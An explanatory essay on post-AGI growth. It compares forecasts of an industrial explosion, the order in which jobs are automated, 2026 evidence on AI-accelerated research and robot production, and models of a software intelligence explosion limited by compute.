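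In this model, however, nobody is better off when output has doubled, because everything the automated sector made has stayed within it. With 13 per cent invested and g = 0.6, total output reaches ten times the old level after about eight years, but most of it is still machinery. People would have to use that machinery to build consumer-goods factories and houses. Even so, the fastest way to reach a distant goal is to build machines first and switch to other goods near the end, just as a driver on a long journey saves time by detouring to a motorway. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem.

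The calculation also covers only one country. If a country with a fifth of the world's output automated alone and had to supply everyone, its output would have to rise about fiftyfold instead of tenfold, which would take a little over two more doublings.

Binder's full model divides the economy into 71 industries and lets a planner choose where to invest, while household consumption stays at today's level. Output of metals and machinery doubles within months because the economy now makes so little of either. Energy grows the slowest of the essential industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything needs energy, Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size.

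If plants run as much as they do today, energy output doubles in 4.3 years, quadruples in 6.2 and reaches eight times its present level in 7.7. With wartime shifts, the first doubling takes only 2.4 years. Half-year construction delays and households that consume half of output raise this to 4.3 years, and the second doubling takes another 2.3. Binder summarises this as about four years for the first doubling and two for the next. The result does not depend much on the saving rate. Even if households consume 80 per cent of output, as they do now, energy output doubles in under six years if there are no construction delays.

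Life might at first seem less abundant. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the short run and factories to hire more people. The second year of an industrial explosion might bring a building boom and high prices, with little sign of approaching post-scarcity.

### AI-directed workers and robots that build robots

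In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect output to rise before there are many robots. In their first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it can watch and advise them as they work. AI also redesigns production and coordinates large projects.

Comparing ordinary workers and firms with the best, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that bringing workers close to the best would roughly double output, and running every firm like a top firm would triple it. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could also double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten. In the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, they expect this rise "within a few years".

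If so, the world could produce nearly enough to make everyone affluent without any new robots. This would be an odd kind of post-scarcity, because a great many people would be doing manual work under constant observation. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people might lose some of their freedom.

The tenfold figure is probably too high because it assumes output depends on labour alone. More workers, each producing more, would also need more steel, machines and electricity. In Binder's model, energy takes about four years to double even when labour is free. Binder also expects much less from better management. A plant that outperforms nine-tenths of its industry produces about 50 per cent more than the average from the same inputs, and only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could change, such as management and research.

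In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The number of the world's robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it could double in about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI to do the thinking, which is close to Binder's figure for the whole economy.

Binder holds technology fixed when calculating growth rates, but Davidson and Hadshar let it improve as production grows. In many industries, costs fall by half after a certain number of doublings in output, and a robot that costs half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Based on records of other industries, they think the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings in their number. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three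 eighteen months, and the next three nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many more follow. Mathematically, this is a growth singularity, and physical limits would have to end it.

Davidson and Hadshar look for those limits in their third stage, nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build things. They conclude that the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, because small objects are quicker to make than large ones and fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days. But fruit flies cannot make machine tools, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that such creatures may be too limited to rebuild an economy.

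Both sets of estimates assume abundant machine intelligence. Binder assumes AGI, while Davidson and Hadshar assume so much AI labour that only physical constraints limit what it can do, and they expect the intelligence explosion to have begun by then. Davidson and Hadshar's figures therefore show how soon abundance could follow very capable AI, but they aren't evidence that it could come before superintelligence. Binder's calculation is the better test of that.

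### Would it really happen?

One reader of Binder's series suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck. The factories that make them are among the most complex in the world and take years to build, and more money may not shorten that time much. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that chip-makers could make up for long delays by expanding more at once. In the fastest-growing version of the economy, data centres account for only 0.5 per cent of output.

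But Binder had not studied the problem in detail and conceded that the tables might hide it within a larger sector. An input-output table records what an industry buys on average. If it groups, for example, the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits with ordinary equipment, it cannot show that a chip factory depends on them. The reader thought the shortage might not come until the fourth doubling, which would still leave room for a tenfold rise (about 3.3 doublings).

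Computing could also cost much more than Binder assumes. The research group Epoch AI stresses in *Explosive Growth from AI* that the cost of human-level AI is uncertain, and that high demand could raise hardware prices, though better technology would probably lower them again. Binder accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but doubts that they would last. At those costs, replacing each worker would take over $3 million of equipment. Such an AI would be too expensive to compete with people for most jobs, so it would not count as AGI, and the industrial explosion would not begin until it became cheaper.

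In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on a forum, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This criticism is fair for the Von Neumann rate, which is by definition a maximum. Input-output tables leave out laws, strikes and investors' caution, and the transition model assumes a planner who never makes a mistake about which factories to build.

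Binder argues that the explosion is likely mainly because countries compete. Suppose two countries start with equal economies that could grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. A country that banned the robots would fall behind even faster, and Binder doubts that every country could agree to a ban and keep to it. Regulation and slow adoption would then delay the explosion by some years without preventing it. This argument for growth is plausible, but it also weakens the case for abundance. Countries that reinvest nearly everything for fear of their rivals have little left for households, and much of what they do not reinvest may go into weapons.

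Other readers asked who would buy all this output, since people need only so many cars. During the build-out, the buyers are mostly other factories, which need machines and steel. Investors must still expect people to want the final products, but that is plausible until everyone is affluent, because most people in the world do not yet have a wealthy American's house or car. They may also lack the money to buy one. One reader pointed out that competition from robots would push wages down while the boom made energy and raw materials more expensive. Demand could then fall short long before people had enough, unless they had income from a source other than work.

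The assumption that technology stands still matters most for whether abundance comes first, and Binder does not expect it to hold. Within a few doublings, Binder writes, AI minds "would vastly outnumber human ones", and the technology they developed would transform production again. Better technology would probably speed up growth, so this does not hurt Binder's own argument, but it weakens the case that abundance would come before superintelligence. Binder allows about a decade between full automation and affluence for all, and during that decade the AI running the factories could also work on improving AI. Superintelligence would come second only if that research proved very hard or people kept AI from doing it.

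## Which work will be automated first?

AI learns some kinds of work before others. If it learns to farm, build and nurse while AI research still needs people, the world could grow rich before anyone makes a superintelligence. If it learns AI research first, superintelligence could arrive while the world still depends on human cooks and bricklayers. Much of the disagreement about whether abundance or superintelligence comes first is therefore about which jobs are hardest to automate.

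### The case for ordinary jobs first

In Epoch AI's 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. They were responding partly to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all presented faster science as a main benefit of AI. Erdil and Barnett expected most of the benefit to come from AI doing everyday work.

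Erdil and Barnett first looked at how much research has contributed to growth. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private firms, and they add about the same amount for publicly funded research, so research accounts for roughly a fifth of the total. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, practice, and firms copying one another.

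American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI that could do any job would earn far more outside the laboratory. Spending may understate the value of research, because research benefits many people besides those who pay for it, but Erdil and Barnett argue that the gap remains even on assumptions generous to research. If research caused all the growth that equipment doesn't explain, 1 per cent more research spending would raise output by about 0.3 per cent, while 1 per cent more labour raises it by about 0.6 per cent.

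Erdil and Barnett also argued that researchers do much more than think. An American survey of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone, including writing, coding and mathematics. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. An AI could write journal articles and grant applications by reasoning alone, but it could not prepare tissue samples or operate an electron microscope. The pattern was similar when they had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations.

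An AI that could do a medical scientist's whole job would therefore need to handle equipment, run a long, complicated project and coordinate with colleagues. Erdil and Barnett reasoned that such an AI could already do most other jobs, so companies would have automated a large part of the workforce by then. They expected the public to notice, because waves of automation would displace workers well before AI transformed science.

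The spending figures are good evidence about where AI would be most valuable, but not about what it will learn to do first. However much people spend on plumbing, companies can't sell a robot plumber that doesn't work. The task count is also weaker evidence about AI research than about medicine, because most of the eight tasks that failed the test involve living things, dangerous substances or laboratory instruments, whereas an AI researcher's experiments are computer programs. But the difficulty of running a long project and working with a team applies to both fields.

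### The case for AI research first

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, and AI research earlier than most other thinking. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work. People who work at computers also leave plenty of records for an AI to learn from, such as documents and meeting notes, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. AI research is also entirely virtual, so an AI doing it doesn't have to deal with physical problems such as jammed doors or slippery floors.

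Robots would also spread more slowly than software. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years.

Erdil and Barnett compare research with ordinary jobs, many of which people do at a desk, while Davidson and Hadshar mainly compare desk work with manual work. Both accounts could be right if AI took over ordinary office jobs first, then AI research, and manual work last. Superintelligence would probably still come before affluence for all in that case, because houses, food and nursing need manual work. For affluence to come first, robots would have to master manual work well before AI mastered AI research, and Erdil and Barnett's argument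 doesn't show that they will.

Readers who discussed the Epoch AI essay on online forums gave several more reasons to expect AI research to go early:

- The first AI workers may be expensive to run. Companies would then use them where they replace the highest salaries, and AI researchers are among the best-paid employees anywhere.
- Research tolerates mistakes. A researcher with ninety-nine bad ideas and one excellent one has done well, but a surgeon with that record has not. An AI that is brilliant but unreliable is therefore more useful in research.
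- Few laws restrict who may do AI research, whereas many other occupations require a qualified human.
- AI companies understand this job better than any other, and they hold detailed records of how their own staff do it.
- Governments that fear their rivals may want AI in chip design and weapons before they want it in shops.

Erdil and Barnett had pointed out that decades of better programming tools had not caused an explosion of research. Other readers questioned this evidence because capable coding agents were still new in 2025 and few organisations had adapted to them. One reader objected that economic output is the wrong measure, since a cure for cancer would be worth more to people than it added to GDP.

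Barnett replied that the essay was about formal research and did not belittle new technology. Inventors also depend on infrastructure, tools and other people's labour, and broad automation would increase the supply of all three. Barnett added that AI would eventually match or surpass people in virtually every kind of work. The reply is a reasonable answer to the objection about value but a much weaker one to the objections about order, because AI research could still be automated first even if it accounted for only a small part of the eventual benefit.

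### Coding is far ahead of the rest of research

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. The multiple was about 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, so most of the increase happened within months.

Eight times as much code yields less than eight times as much research, because researchers also do other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose they used to spend half their time on code and half on this other work. If extra code is useless without more of the other work, they can at most double their output, by spending the hours they save on the other work. If code can partly replace the other work, they gain more. A standard formula takes output to be the square root of the product of code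 and other work, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The true gain could be smaller, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose and people now ask for programs they once thought weren't worth writing.

METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the effect more directly by studying Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

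Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check these results. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. The share of the acceleration due to AI is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

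An experiment on a single task avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two generations of AI, but on this task participants could tell whether an idea worked by timing the program.

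AI does much worse when it has to come up with the idea itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt by recent leading models achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, even though the models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. One invention is a small sample, and much progress in AI comes from careful engineering rather than new methods. But the result suggests that current models cannot replace the people who decide what to try.

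Ordinary office work is not fully automated either. Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The two best models scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November, Hong repeated the exercise with six models, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In an earlier attempt, a colleague found that AI failed at every task it was given, so progress has been quick, although the tests differed.

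AI can't yet do whole office jobs or whole research jobs, so these results don't settle which will be automated first. But they weaken one part of Erdil and Barnett's case, because AI can speed up research before it can do a researcher's whole job, and it seems to be doing so already at Anthropic. Whether that speedup can grow into an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much computing power the experiments need, which the next section covers.

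The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI research to be automated first, for a related reason. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with sceptics that current models cannot simply take over white-collar work, because they lack basic learning abilities. But AI has progressed very quickly in fields where answers are easy to check, and Patel thinks this bodes well for its ability to do AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030. Owen and Bye's result is a reason for caution, since checking whether a training method works is much easier than thinking of one.

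### Robots are cheap but not yet very useful

Automation of physical work is much further behind. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) found that most of the growth in production was in China.

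Specialised robots sell far better. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, mainly for electronics and car factories, and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. But a robot vacuum cleaner can't cook or lay bricks, so an economy without workers would need either a different machine for every job or general-purpose robots.

Sales of humanoid robots are rising quickly, but the totals depend on what counts as a humanoid. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models, counted 36,000 sales in the first half of 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Only 6,000 of these were full-size humanoids with AI control, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026). Tesla was still preparing its humanoid, Optimus, for large-scale production. The American company Agility has a factory that makes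 between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, and its target is 10,000.

The prices of humanoid robots have already fallen a lot. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for $13,500, and that the Norwegian company 1X rents out a household model for $499 a month. The parts of a Chinese-made humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025, and Bank of America expects this to fall below $17,000 by 2030. Western companies still spend $90,000 to $100,000 on each trial robot.

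Binder's calculations assumed a robot body costing $30,000, which looks reasonable. Making the robot useful is harder. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a meeting of G20 ministers in September that this depends on AI software, onboard chips and dexterity, especially in the hands. Hands also make robots harder to build. The current Optimus has about 50 actuators (the motors and gears that move a joint) in each hand, far more than the simpler designs Denain and Rivière use for their estimates.

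Denain and Rivière ask how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that slow a motor's rotation to produce enough force to move a heavy limb. The world's entire current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

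Reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making, so Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand. They also looked at past emergencies. Growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold during the Second World War, but American synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, despite enormous government spending.

The table compares their estimate with other forecasts, including JPMorgan's, which Gunn reports in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (2026).

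| Forecast | Number of humanoids | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America: shipments in 2026 | 90,000 | Fortune |
| JPMorgan: made in the United States in 2030 | 300,000 to 400,000 | Gunn |
| Bank of America: shipments in 2030 | 1.2 million | Fortune |
| Epoch AI: yearly rate at the end of 2030, after a jump in demand | 1.5 to 3 million "clearly achievable"; 5 to 10 million plausible | Denain and Rivière |
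| Elon Musk: total in existence by 2031 | at least 100 million | EconoTimes |

Musk's figure would require production to keep doubling about every six months, as it did from 2022 to 2025. Denain and Rivière doubt that it will, because doubling is much easier when an industry makes only a few thousand machines. Bank forecasts also deserve some suspicion, since Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the 2035 market sixfold in one revision, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

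Even the high end of Epoch AI's range would replace few workers at first. Suppose the world had ten million capable humanoids in 2031, and each did the work of three people by running day and night. Together they would do the work of 30 million people, which is 1.5 per cent of the total if two billion people do physical work. The number of robots would have to double about six more times to match them all, which would take until about 2037 at one doubling a year. This calculation is optimistic about when robots become useful, but it leaves out improvements in their design and the redesign of factories around them. A superintelligence could speed up both, but then superintelligence would have come before abundance.

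### Erdil's later forecast

Erdil's own timelines have become much shorter. In Epoch AI's 2025 podcast on AGI timelines, Erdil expected AI to be able to do any remote job by about 2055. By November 2026, Erdil worked at Google DeepMind and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation, as Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The new date is about fifteen years earlier, even though full automation is a harder goal because it normally includes manual work.

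Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the whole process of AI research in 2027, and that an intelligence explosion will probably produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance of such an explosion by then at about 20 per cent, and mainly doubts that AI could improve itself many times over with a fixed stock of computing power and little new data.

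Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry and do similarly simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. That would be real progress, but far short of the robot workforce that Denain and Rivière imagine at the end of the same year.

Superintelligence could still come before abundance even if Erdil is right to doubt an early intelligence explosion. If full automation arrived in 2040, followed by the decade of building that Binder describes, everyone would be affluent by about 2050. AI would still have those ten years to develop superintelligence first.

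## Could AI research speed itself up while the rest of the economy stands still?

Building enough factories for affluence would take years even with AGI. AI might improve itself much sooner, because it could do so on existing chips. If a company automated its AI research, the automated researchers could find ways to do the same work with less computing. The same chips could then run more or better researchers, who would improve the software again. This is called a software intelligence explosion. It requires no new factories or power stations, so it is the most direct way for superintelligence to arrive while the economy still looks ordinary.

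The workforce of AI researchers could be enormous from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do a person's day of work. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million human researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, but even if it needed a hundred times as much, the chips could still do the work of 200,000 researchers.

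### When progress accelerates

More researchers do not guarantee ever faster progress, because they find the easiest ideas first. Economists have a standard model of research that includes both effects. If S is the quality of the software and R is research effort,

dS/dt = c × S^(1−b) × R^a.

Here c is a constant, and a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

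Once AI does all the research, R is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting R = kS and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

(1/S) × dS/dt = c × k^a × S^(a−b).

The growth rate rises as software improves only if r = a/b is greater than one. If r equals one, software improves at a steady percentage rate. If r is below one, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly.

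If b = 1 and a = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.2. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. If a = 0.8 instead, each doubling divides the growth rate by about 1.15, and the next takes about 15 per cent longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long Chan and colleagues say software advances now take to double training efficiency. The last row uses their averages of published estimates, a = 1.40 and b = 1.01.

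| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 7.6 years | 16 months |
| 1.0 | Same | 3.8 years | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.2 years | 6 weeks |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years | 12 days |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. Binder expects the first doubling of the physical economy to take about four years, so in the last two rows most of the explosion would be over before the economy had doubled once. But after one year, software has doubled about three times if r is 1.2 and 2.4 times if r is 0.8, so a year of good data might not show which value of r is correct.

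### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides the main estimates of r. It uses the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compares its growth with the improvement of software in three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are very uncertain. In two fields, the range that Ho and Whitfill think 90 per cent likely to contain the true value extends well below one, to 0.73 and 0.38. The whole range is above one only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.2.

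Papers are a poor measure of what happens inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. If software has improved at a constant rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the inputs used to improve it. They put the continuous growth rates at 1.1 for software, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, and gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about two-thirds of the spending. That makes r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96, just below the threshold.

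Both methods could overestimate or underestimate r. They leave out research that companies borrow from universities or other fields. If university research grew more slowly than the companies' own, total research effort rose less than estimated, and the true r is higher. But companies were also buying far more computing power throughout the period, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from that. Chan and colleagues note that this would make the estimates of r too high for a period when the stock of chips hardly grows.

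It is also unclear what S should measure. The model treats better software as more researchers, but a million copies of a weak researcher might not match one excellent researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better software: it gets more research from each chip, and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Estimates of r don't yet make that distinction. They are also based on how efficiently AI is trained, but the number of copies the chips can support depends on how efficiently it runs.

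Using their averaged figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that within about a year and a half of full automation, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers first replace thousands of people.

Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, sets a demanding standard for such an explosion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Software alone would have to raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. Effective training compute is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times as much as GPT-2, which appeared about four years earlier and was barely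 coherent. Davidson's standard therefore requires at least a comparable leap in under a year. With the averaged estimates and no initial jump, a 100,000-fold increase would take about 19 months.

### Experiments also need chips

AI systems that do research need to test their ideas, and their experiments use the same scarce chips that the systems themselves run on. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold and the number of chips does not, most of the new researchers may be unable to run experiments. Erdil and Barnett made this their main objection to a software explosion in the essay on broad automation. Epoch AI had earlier judged such an explosion about as likely as not when considering research effort alone, but Erdil and Barnett thought the need for experiments made it unlikely.

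How serious the shortage is depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Nobody had a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. They wrote that at that value, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

Davidson was unsure how they had reached that figure, and reconstructed the argument with the usual formula for combining two inputs. The table shows the formula's results when computing power is fixed and both inputs are equally important at the start.

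| Number of researchers multiplied by | Pace of progress, elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 3.7 times | 6.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 4.5 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
| No limit | 5.0 times | 32 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.7, no number of researchers could make progress much more than five times as fast as before (Davidson rounds the inputs and gets six). The acceleration would stop well before that ceiling. Let e be the percentage by which research effort rises when the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent. Progress then accelerates only while r × e is above one. Suppose r is 1.9, the highest of the central estimates, and e starts at 0.75. The product is 1.43, so progress speeds up at first. But as researchers become plentiful, each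 adds less, and e falls. By the time software is ten times as efficient, e is 0.53, the product is 1.0 and progress stops accelerating. That matches Erdil and Barnett's claim. Even this much acceleration requires generous assumptions. If e started at 0.5, as in the table, the product would be 0.95 and progress would never accelerate.

Even a higher elasticity might not be enough for an explosion. At an elasticity of exactly 1, there is no ceiling and e stays constant, but if two-thirds of the research budget goes to computing, e is only one-third. Ho and Whitfill point out that this divides all their estimates of r by three, which puts them all below 1.

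Davidson has several replies. Economists estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its average one. Estimates of the elasticity are also closer to one over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in weeks.

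Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not computing power itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow together, and the deduction for fixed computing power largely disappears.

That works only if small experiments are informative. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest model's training run, better software doesn't help, because companies use the efficiency to train a more capable model and the experiments grow with it. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is fair evidence against a strict limit, but companies were also hiring quickly over those years, which may have hidden a milder one.

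Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power in AI research. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how each company's computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could easily replace chips. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, it was −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which means that researchers could not replace experiments at all.

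Neither result deserves much confidence, because the study has only 27 observations and assumes that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the results, but an error that changed over time could. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only a tenth. If the experiments' share in earlier years was anything like the one-quarter that the study assumes, it must have risen a great deal by 2024.

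Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If so, a shortage of chips would hardly matter early on but might stop the explosion after software had improved by several orders of magnitude. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that an explosion of the size described above happens despite the shortage. That range is wide, and much of it is consistent with Erdil and Barnett's view that such an explosion is unlikely.

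### Scale, data and training time

Some software improvements may only work on large models. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they outgrow the available chips. AI researchers could then invent excellent algorithms but get little from them until new data centres were built.

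Training a leading model can also take three months or more. In the last row of the table of doublings, software would be doubling in 12 days by the end, so a company would have to improve its models without retraining them from scratch. Companies already do some of this by training existing models further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically made training runs more efficient, so the runs might become steadily shorter.

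Training data could also run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to learn every job in the economy, but argues that AI researchers would first invent algorithms that need less. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed objects that AI needs data to master research in the first place. He argues that judging which experiments are promising, or coordinating dozens of projects, takes experience that a company can't simply generate. Reed's objection gives more reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will start early than to doubt that one already under way will continue. Forethought also expects data to slow progress.

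### An explosion in narrow skills

The loop requires only that AI be good at improving AI, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce goods and services. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad abilities, and therefore GDP, grew no faster than before. The team thinks this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expects it mainly in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics.

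AI research could speed itself up in this way while the rest of the economy stood still. But an AI that excelled only at AI research would not be a superintelligence, so a narrow explosion could end with neither superintelligence nor abundance. It would lead to superintelligence if it produced something more general, such as an algorithm that learns new subjects from very little data.

A narrow acceleration could also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if AI makes it free, the other process still costs $50 million, so efficiency can only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short acceleration a growth spurt.

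*An apple picking model for AI R&D* finds a similar division in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People made the deeper contributions, including Muon, a new training method that cut the time by 21 per cent. AI has done well at making code faster. In January 2026, an AI system beat the best human versions of one piece of chip-level code by over 15 per cent. The experts who had set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best humans, but better executed. This work is valuable, but there is a limit to how fast a given piece of code can become.

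### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By their rough estimate, progress would accelerate without more staff or chips if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

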